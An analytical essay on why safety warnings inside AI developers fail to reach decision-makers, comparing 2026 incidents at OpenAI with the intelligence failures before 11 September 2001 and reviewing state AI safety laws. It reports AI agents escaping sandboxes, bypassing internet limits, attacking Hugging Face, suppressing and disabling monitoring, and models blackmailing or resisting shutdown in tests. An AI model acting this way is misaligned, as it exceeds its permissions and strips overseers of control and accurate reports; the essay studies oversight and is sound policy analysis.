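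The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that nobody told OpenAI's directors about the lapse. They found out because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. If she is right, this was a vertical failure, since the directors had the authority to demand an explanation and the people who briefed them did not mention the lapse. Kokotajlo added that the joint safety board, once it learned of the test, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely, which would be a failure to act by a different body.

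Kokotajlo was also one of 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter of June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels failed.

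OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter gives little evidence of how often managers had blocked a warning, because its signers asked for channels and did not list cases. It does show that some people who had worked at these companies did not trust the existing channels, which is a reason to expect that they used them less.

OpenAI later gave staff a clearer place to take a concern. In April 2025 it said it had put all its safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But the people responsible changed repeatedly. The committee's leadership rotates each year, and by then the company had lost two heads of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, in less than a year and had spread the team's work among several others. Even with the committee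 in place, early signs did not reach the responsible leaders before the attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The most serious accusation that OpenAI overrode its own staff concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, and herself. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier.

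In June 2025 she described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged the account. About a dozen OpenAI employees then debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which draws on the same report.

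OpenAI agrees that it considered telling the police, but says the activity did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It adds that a lower threshold would invade users' privacy and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

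By November 2026, survivors, victims' relatives, the provincial government and the school district had filed 41 lawsuits. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes many of the competing accounts.

| Question | The plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers recommend? | They found a credible threat and wanted to alert the Canadian police | The company concluded that the case fell below its threshold |
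| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, and Altman ratified it | Lehane was not involved and the investigators do not report to him |
| What about her second account? | OpenAI failed to act when she opened it | The company did not know of it until after the shootings |

The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, called the part about Lehane "absolutely false." He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, so someone in his part of the company probably made the decision. In his statement to NPR, he did not say who made it, or whether he or Altman knew at the time.

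The warning certainly got past the first reviewers, because OpenAI considered referring the case to the police. It is less certain that the company's leaders made the decision, since that claim comes from the Journal's anonymous sources. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says that safety teams flagged the chats and that the leadership did not notify the police, which leaves open whether anyone asked the leadership. If senior executives heard the reviewers' recommendation and rejected it, the case supports the second claim about AI developers and counts against the first. If a middle manager closed the matter, it is a vertical failure like the one in the Moussaoui case.

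On either account there was also a horizontal failure. The police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. They did not know what she had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI's reviewers probably did not know about the visits. Someone who knew both would have had much more reason to worry than the company or the police had.

The word "imminent" in OpenAI's threshold probably did more harm than any single manager. The company may have been right that nothing was imminent, since the attack was eight months away, but such a rule screens out early warnings, which leave the most time to respond. The legal test for a warrant had a similar effect in the Moussaoui case.

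A lower threshold would also have led police to visit harmless people. Nobody can estimate how many they would have visited for each dangerous one, because OpenAI has not said how many accounts its reviewers debated that summer.

In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI says that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It also says that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The first point is a fair answer to anyone who thinks OpenAI had been told the target. It is a weaker answer to the reviewers, since the police would have needed only her name. The usage figures may even hurt the company. If they cover both accounts, she kept using ChatGPT for months after the ban, and the ban's main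 effect was that OpenAI lost track of someone it had already identified.

In the same motion, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police. California law can require psychotherapists to protect third parties from a patient, and the husband of one victim wants the court to apply that duty to OpenAI. The company replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

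Documents could settle who decided, but OpenAI has resisted releasing several kinds of them. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). In October OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce records of its policies and of its products' interactions with the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has also asked the California court to keep the full chat history sealed, arguing that publication could affect the police investigation. On 17 December, a judge is due to hear a request to unseal the records.

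The chats would show how alarming the messages looked to the reviewers, but only the company's internal messages from June 2025 would show how far up the recommendation went.

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems are the people who make money from them. If so, no one outside the company could have noticed that its reviewers disagreed with the decision.

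### Leaders who already have the warning

The second claim can be supported without leaked documents, because the leaders of these companies describe the danger publicly. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein calls the industry "remarkably transparent" about it. He cites a 20,000-word essay from January 2026 in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of an attack that could cause millions of casualties. He also lists tests in which, according to the companies, their own models used blackmail or resisted being shut down.

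The warnings became stronger in September. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

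Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. The equivalent in 2001 would have been the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit making such a statement publicly under his own name.

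More than 1,300 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz describe the signatories as computer scientists and say the letter deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it.

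All this makes it hard to argue that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are unaware of the general danger, but they have committed to less than they have called for. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments, but Anthropic promised to do only the first on its own. Altman promised to match it. Evaluators may find more problems, but neither promise obliges a company to slow down when they do.

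Anthropic had once made a promise of that kind, committing in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the commitment in February 2026 and under the new policy would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. With a pledge to pause, a leader decides how to respond to a certain warning before commercial pressure can affect the decision. Without one, the leader has to weigh the warning against the cost of stopping when that cost is highest.

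The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company mainly helps its less careful rivals. This argument also makes it consistent for Amodei to have given up a promise to stop alone and then, less than seven months later, asked everyone to slow down together. But every company in the race can use the same argument to justify not acting on a warning.

Some critics doubt that the leaders mean what they say. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, told his followers that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Axios reported that OpenAI says it is building safeguards no government yet requires, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. But Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that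 the company did not have such a policy yet.

The two claims can also both be true of one company. A chief executive may believe in the general danger and still not know what the company's agents did last week. Watson was in that position in 2001, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have been in it before the attack on Hugging Face. Public essays are good evidence that leaders have the general warning, but almost no evidence about whether specific warnings reach them.

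### What made developers stop

The best evidence against both claims is that developers did stop some work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

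OpenAI paused training again in September. On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

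A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These three decisions are not equally strong evidence that an internal warning can be enough. The August pause is weak evidence because it followed an already public attack on another company. Staff had seen agents misbehaving in May and June, but the tests continued. The September pause is better evidence, because the agent seems to have done no serious damage that day. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of the three. The warning came from the company's own tests, the model had harmed no outsider, and acting on the warning meant giving up a planned product. The test results must have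 reached someone who had the power to stop the release and did so.

However, all three came after July. A recent failure had probably made leaders more receptive, as in Dahl's New York case of 1993, and journalists, politicians and a foreign parliament were now watching them. It is unknown whether they would shelve a model without a recent failure or that scrutiny.

Each of the stops also followed a specific warning about a particular model or test. The general warnings, including those from the companies' own chief scientists and chief executives, did not halt anything on their own. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's essay. This pattern fits Dahl's view of general warnings. It also makes the first claim more important than it might seem when so many leaders are already alarmed, because a specific warning only works if somebody passes it up.

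### Washington's answer

The companies say they cannot safely slow down alone and have asked governments to make everyone slow down. They have therefore passed the warning one level up, to the only people who could bind all the American developers at once. Sanger and Volz reported that when President Trump was asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any". He worried that the United States might fail to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

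One of two explanations for the refusal is that the failure is vertical, with policymakers not getting a full and accurate account of the risks. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told NBC that the White House was getting flawed information about the risks, according to The Indian Express (2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suspected that policymakers and the public might be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg." If so, better reporting from the companies would help.

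Bessent, however, argued that falling behind China would be worse than the technology's dangers, which he did not dispute. A fuller account of what OpenAI's agents had done would not answer that argument. This is not a failure by Ikani's political standard. Anyone who calls the refusal a failure to act has to show that the danger outweighs the risk of losing the race, or that the United States could slow down without losing it.

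Trump may also be hearing conflicting advice. As Sanger and Volz note, many computer scientists think the warnings are inflated.

The administration has responded to some warnings. In May 2026 Trump cancelled an executive order that would have asked companies to submit new models for government review before release. He did so hours before he was due to sign it, because he feared it would hamper the industry. Soon afterwards he signed a similar order with a shorter review, according to Easterly (2026), in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*. The White House now has a task force on what the administration calls "super intelligence". In November two senators, one from each party, wrote to its chair for the second time in recent weeks, saying that the country's cyber defences were not keeping up with AI.

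In a small example from the same month, unvetted information about AI reached a cabinet secretary. After failures at airports, banks and Microsoft, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that AI might be to blame. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026) reports that his source was someone in the technology industry whom he would not name. A day earlier, the transportation secretary had attributed the grounding of flights to a router upgrade in Arkansas, and Microsoft blamed its own outage on a network upgrade. If this is how information about AI reaches the cabinet, Harris has a point about its quality, although the error in this case exaggerated the danger.

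### How far the comparison with 2001 holds

Harris also said that evidence of AI systems acting on their own deserves to be taken as seriously as the intelligence before 11 September. The Oman Observer's opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) had already made that comparison on 25 August. It borrows Tenet's phrase for its title and recalls the Phoenix memo and the two hijackers who had entered the country. Its author claims to have led CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, from 2021 to 2025, which was Jen Easterly's job. Easterly mentioned in MeriTalk's *Easterly Voices Urgent Need to Set AI Regulatory Landscape* that she had earlier been head of counterterrorism at the White House.

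Harris and Easterly use the same analogy but diagnose different problems. Harris thinks the President is badly informed, while Easterly thinks the signs are visible but nobody assembles them into a picture that compels a decision. She proposes a weekly council of developers and security officials that would send its assessment to one accountable person in the White House. Her view is closer to the 9/11 Commission's complaint about hospital specialists without an attending physician than to a complaint about a president who ignored his brief.

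The public warnings about AI resemble the brief of August 2001 in some respects. They are mostly general, and they combine old evidence with recent incidents whose meaning experts dispute. The incidents have so far caused little serious harm, which makes them easy to dismiss, as Easterly says. A president today could also take the same false comfort from hearing that the developers are investigating their own agents as Bush took from the FBI's 70 investigations.

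The differences matter more for deciding what has failed. The August brief went to a handful of people and stayed secret for years, whereas anyone can read Pachocki or Amodei. Al Qaeda hid its plans from the CIA, but an AI developer owns the system it is worried about, keeps records of what its agents do and can switch them off. Specific warnings should therefore be far easier to get than they were in 2001, and a developer that misses them has less excuse.

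Leaders' motives differ too. Nobody in the Bush administration wanted anything from al Qaeda, so officials had little reason to resist the precautions they took abroad. AI companies and the White House want what the technology offers and are being asked to give some of it up. Bush and Rice also thought the danger at home was being handled, whereas Amodei and Pachocki continue to build AI while saying openly that nobody has it under control.

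The comparison is also more persuasive because readers know the attack took place. Easterly acknowledges that not every warning justifies drastic action, and she writes that her proposal does not require believing a catastrophe is likely. Someone reading the same evidence in 2026 does not know whether it resembles the summer of 2001 or the many threats that officials took seriously and that came to nothing.

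## How to tell which failure AI developers are prone to, and which rules address each

OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach at least 29 days before the company told the Australian government. This delay was a horizontal failure if the decision-maker is OpenAI's chief executive, because the government was then an outsider at risk. It was a vertical failure if the decision-maker is the state, because the warning didn't reach officials with the power to act. Anyone counting the incidents of 2026 has to decide who the decision-maker is first, or the same evidence will support either classification.

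### Who the decision-maker is

The choice changes how two of the best-documented incidents are classified.

| Incident | If the chief executive is the decision-maker | If the state is the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Horizontal, because OpenAI did not warn a party at risk | Vertical, with at least 29 days lost at OpenAI and nine more before the prime minister's office heard |
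| Tumbler Ridge | A failure to act if senior executives rejected the reviewers' advice, or vertical if a middle manager did, and also horizontal towards the police | Vertical whoever rejected the advice, because the police never received the warning |

The change is greater for Tumbler Ridge. If the chief executive is the decision-maker, the label depends on who at OpenAI made the decision, which is disputed. If the police are the decision-maker, the dispute doesn't affect the label, because everyone at OpenAI was an intermediary.

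Which decision-maker to name depends on the decision. Services Australia could take its portal offline and the police could visit a house, but neither could stop a training run at OpenAI. Most of the argument about AI developers is over whether they should keep training, testing and releasing their models, and for that decision the chief executive is the better choice for now. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its AI safety law, but the law does not let any official halt a model's training.

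On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, seeking a court order to make the company change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, the state will hold part of the authority that now belongs to the chief executive, and hiding a similar incident from the state would be a vertical failure. The share of vertical failures could therefore rise even if no company behaves differently.

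### Why the public cases cannot give rates

A horizontal failure often leaves a victim who can raise the alarm, as Hugging Face and RubyGems did. When a manager stops a warning inside a company, outsiders may not notice. The public learned of the possible vertical failures at OpenAI mainly from people who had left, anonymous sources and lawsuits.

Suppose a company has 100 horizontal and 100 vertical failures in a year, and outsiders expose 40% of the horizontal ones while leaks and lawsuits expose 5% of the vertical ones. The public would see 40 horizontal failures and five vertical ones, and would conclude that horizontal failures were eight times as common. Even if vertical failures were four times as common, the public would see twice as many horizontal ones.

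Nobody knows what percentage of model escapes go undisclosed. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* asked how often models had escaped control at companies that chose not to disclose it, and noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such cases. Meta acknowledged its own within weeks, so the other companies' silence had been poor evidence that their models hadn't escaped.

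Official investigations have since produced larger numbers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks on outsiders. The count also does not show which managers heard about each incident. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says it still does not know the full scope because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions". The office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

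The lawsuits do not yet establish which failure occurred. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. If leaders ignored the signs, they failed to act, but if they missed them, the cause may have been a vertical failure or poor detection. Florida's attorney general was more definite in June, saying that OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). However, that suit mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT users, and a prosecutor announcing a case is not a neutral source. No court has ruled on California's allegations.

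OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair reason not to rank the companies by their known incidents, since a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. But the reply does not rebut the charge that OpenAI missed the signs.

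Independent ratings of the companies have a similar weakness. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. Such grades can show whether a company has published a reporting policy, but they are a poor guide to whether an engineer's warning gets past the first manager.

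### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would be dated internal records of who knew what. Ikani used 23 public records to trace which warnings governments had issued, when and to whom. An investigator with access to a developer's messages could trace warnings in much finer detail, recording when a monitoring tool raised an alert and when the managers, executives, other teams and affected outsiders each heard about it.

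Each view predicts a different pattern in those records:

- If horizontal failures are the main problem, executives will have learned of incidents quickly while other teams and the victims went without the information.
- If vertical failures are, alerts will have stopped with supervisors or middle managers.
- If failures to act are, the alerts will be in executives' inboxes with no adequate order following them.

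The investigator would have to sample from all the serious alerts, including those that came to nothing. Starting from the known disasters would repeat the 9/11 Commission's problem of working backwards from the hijackers. Whoever judges which alerts deserved an executive's attention should not know how each incident ended.

Even complete access to the records might not be enough. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. An alert that an agent suppressed would never reach a person, so there would be no record of a manager failing to pass it on. Investigators would need to compare the alerts with separate records of what the agents had done.

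Someone outside the company should choose what to examine. METR and Redwood Research had access to evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI invited them. The fullest accounts of vertical failure before September 2001 came from the Justice Department's inspector general and the 9/11 Commission, which could compare officials' memories with their emails and notes. A subpoena gives a state some of that power over a company, although California still has unanswered questions after issuing one. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states also seeking answers about the breach.

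An anonymous survey of staff would reveal warnings that nobody wrote down. It could ask whether employees had seen something dangerous in the past year, whom they told and whether they heard back. An outside body would have to run it, because staff may not trust an employer's promise of anonymity, and it would have to ask the same questions at several companies. The Future of Life Institute's survey could not do this because it went to the companies themselves. But staff often do not know what happened after they told their manager, so a survey would be better at measuring how often people stay silent than how often warnings are blocked.

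Test reports could fill that gap. An evaluator would give a realistic but invented warning to an engineer who had agreed to help, then record how far up it went, how long it took and how much of its detail remained. Sending a similar warning to another team would test horizontal sharing. Developers could also send test messages to the governments and companies they might have to warn. A test message to Services Australia might have revealed that nobody was monitoring the address OpenAI later used.

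A few people would need to know about each test so that nobody shut down a real service because of it. The results would also be imprecise. If 24 of 100 test reports reached the chief executive, the true rate would probably be between about 17% and 33%. Few companies could run 100 tests a year without staff learning to recognise them, and staff who expect tests may take real warnings less seriously.

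### What the rules open and leave closed

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but only California's was in force. The table compares these laws with the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI and the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

| Rule | Start | Link it opens | Deadline | What it leaves closed |
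|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, staff reports | January 2026 | Safety staff to officers and directors | Every quarter | Staff in other roles, and dangers short of a catastrophe |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | January 2026 | Developer to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Break-ins that injure nobody, and word to the victim |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developer to the state | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The same break-ins, and staff to directors |
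| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Developer to the state, staff through confidential channels, and auditors to the public | 72 or 24 hours for incidents, yearly for audits | Whatever the company's own standards omit |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Developer to European regulators, and named people responsible for risk inside the company | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies that do not sign |
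| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | Test results to outside experts | None in law | Any duty to act on what they find |

The most direct remedy for vertical failure is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees an anonymous way to report danger. The developer must tell the employee each month what it has done about the report, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with a director whom the employee accuses. Such a system might have helped someone at OpenAI who doubted that the board was hearing the truth about the company's safety processes.

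A quarter can be too long to wait, though. OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet on about 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report made that day could have reached the directors after the attack and still met the legal deadline.

The definitions also leave out many of the people and dangers in the 2026 incidents. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer repairing an outage might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Unless they are reporting that the company broke this law, covered employees must also believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An employee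 who has noticed odd messages between agents may have an important piece of a warning without being able to claim such a danger.

The definition of an incident that a company must report to the state is similarly narrow. Three of its four parts require death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. According to KQED, that exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, though it might not apply to a test of hacking. Even if it didn't apply, the state would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

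The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition but makes reporting harder to delay. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. If the Medicare breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI explained that it was still validating the facts, but under New York's rule that wouldn't justify a delay once it had a reasonable belief. Large developers must also give New York the names of three contacts, which should help officials ask about anything strange they notice.

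Both states' incident reports go to the government, and neither law requires a developer to tell an organisation when the developer's model has entered its systems. Officials may pass a report to other government bodies, but a company like Hugging Face could still hear nothing. California must also let only staff with a "specific need to know" see its files on the risks of models used inside companies. The same kind of need-to-know test hindered sharing between agencies before September 2001.

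Illinois adds a check on what companies say about themselves, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as a shift from developers' own documents to independent verification. Auditors must examine large developers every year from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in the other two states. Companies must publish redacted versions of the audits, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law also creates confidential channels for staff, which New York's law lacks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

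The audits could provide some of the evidence needed to tell the failures apart, if auditors look at dated messages as well as written policies. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits will test whether a company follows its own standards. After OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, an auditor could have found no violation of the company's rules on reporting such activity, because it had no settled rules.

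The European code comes closest to dealing with barriers between teams. Companies that sign it agree to say who oversees serious risks, who manages them and who checks that work. This might have prevented the confusion over whether the attack on Hugging Face was a security matter or a case of misalignment. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. It is less clear how the code applies when the company has never released the model responsible. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

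Embedded evaluators could see problems before anyone was harmed, which would make public evidence less one-sided. How much they help depends on whom they may tell. If they report only to the managers who run the tests, those managers can still block a warning. A right to address the board would reduce vertical stovepiping, and permission to warn outsiders as well would reduce horizontal stovepiping. Independence would also matter, since evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill have a reason to soften their warnings.

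None of these rules ensures that leaders respond well to a warning. California's comes closest, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A promise in that framework to pause in dangerous conditions would have some legal force. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises.

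The legislators behind the three state laws seem to accept that their laws are not enough. In September they asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outsiders checking that everyone kept to it. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a pact would address the failure to act more directly than another reporting deadline would, but the companies would have to agree to it.

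### The costs of opening channels

Requiring more reports makes the important ones harder to find. If California had required a report on each of the 80 or more losses of control, officials would have had to work out which ones mattered while knowing less about the systems than OpenAI did. The narrow definition of an incident reduces that burden, but it also excludes the minor cases that might have revealed a pattern. A short monthly list of minor cases, with immediate notice of any break-in, would be a reasonable compromise.

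OpenAI now wants a broader law. In August it called for California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would mainly improve detection. As quoted, the proposal does not require developers to tell the victim what they find, and failure to do so was the longer-running problem in the German wiki case.

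Wider channels could also encourage unvetted piping, in which raw accounts of strange behaviour reach leaders who cannot interpret them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the Hugging Face attack as models going "rogue". According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she thought such language led people to confuse autonomy with faulty rewards on a task the developer had set. Bonta, who is much harsher about OpenAI, also complains about "science fiction fantasies". A leader who reads that a model went rogue may ask whether it has intentions of its own, when the useful question is why the test system could reach the internet. Specialists should therefore describe what the agent did and what remains uncertain, but they should not be able to delay the report until they finish their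 analysis.

Some details are dangerous to share. A report on how an agent broke into a system could help a criminal do the same before the owner has fixed the weakness. California and New York let companies redact the safety documents they publish to protect security and trade secrets, but the companies must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Both states also exempt incident reports from public records laws. These precautions are sensible, but trade secrecy is a broad excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell when a company is using it to hide something embarrassing.

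After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI, the attacker's developer, said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders, so it and Hugging Face largely agreed about sharing information. They disagree with more cautious people mostly about when to publish. A developer protects the victim better by telling it privately at once and publishing the technical details after a repair than by staying silent or publishing everything immediately.

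The companies that must pay for outside audits also have practical objections. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that there are no accredited auditors or agreed methods for the audits Illinois requires. This is a good reason for the delay until 2028 but a weak one for having no audits, since few people will train as auditors if no company is required to hire them.

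Critics worry that openness will earn companies too much credit. David Krueger, one of the researchers who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, said people should not celebrate OpenAI for disclosing the attack and that he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk." He is right that disclosure did not make the models safer, but it did lead Anthropic to find its own breaches.

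The lawsuit may discourage such openness. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including the count of 80 incidents and the report that agents had disabled monitoring. Some lawyers at other developers may advise their clients to investigate less or write less down, as GM's employees did with safety problems. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting lower penalties for incidents that companies report promptly and higher ones for incidents that someone else discovers.
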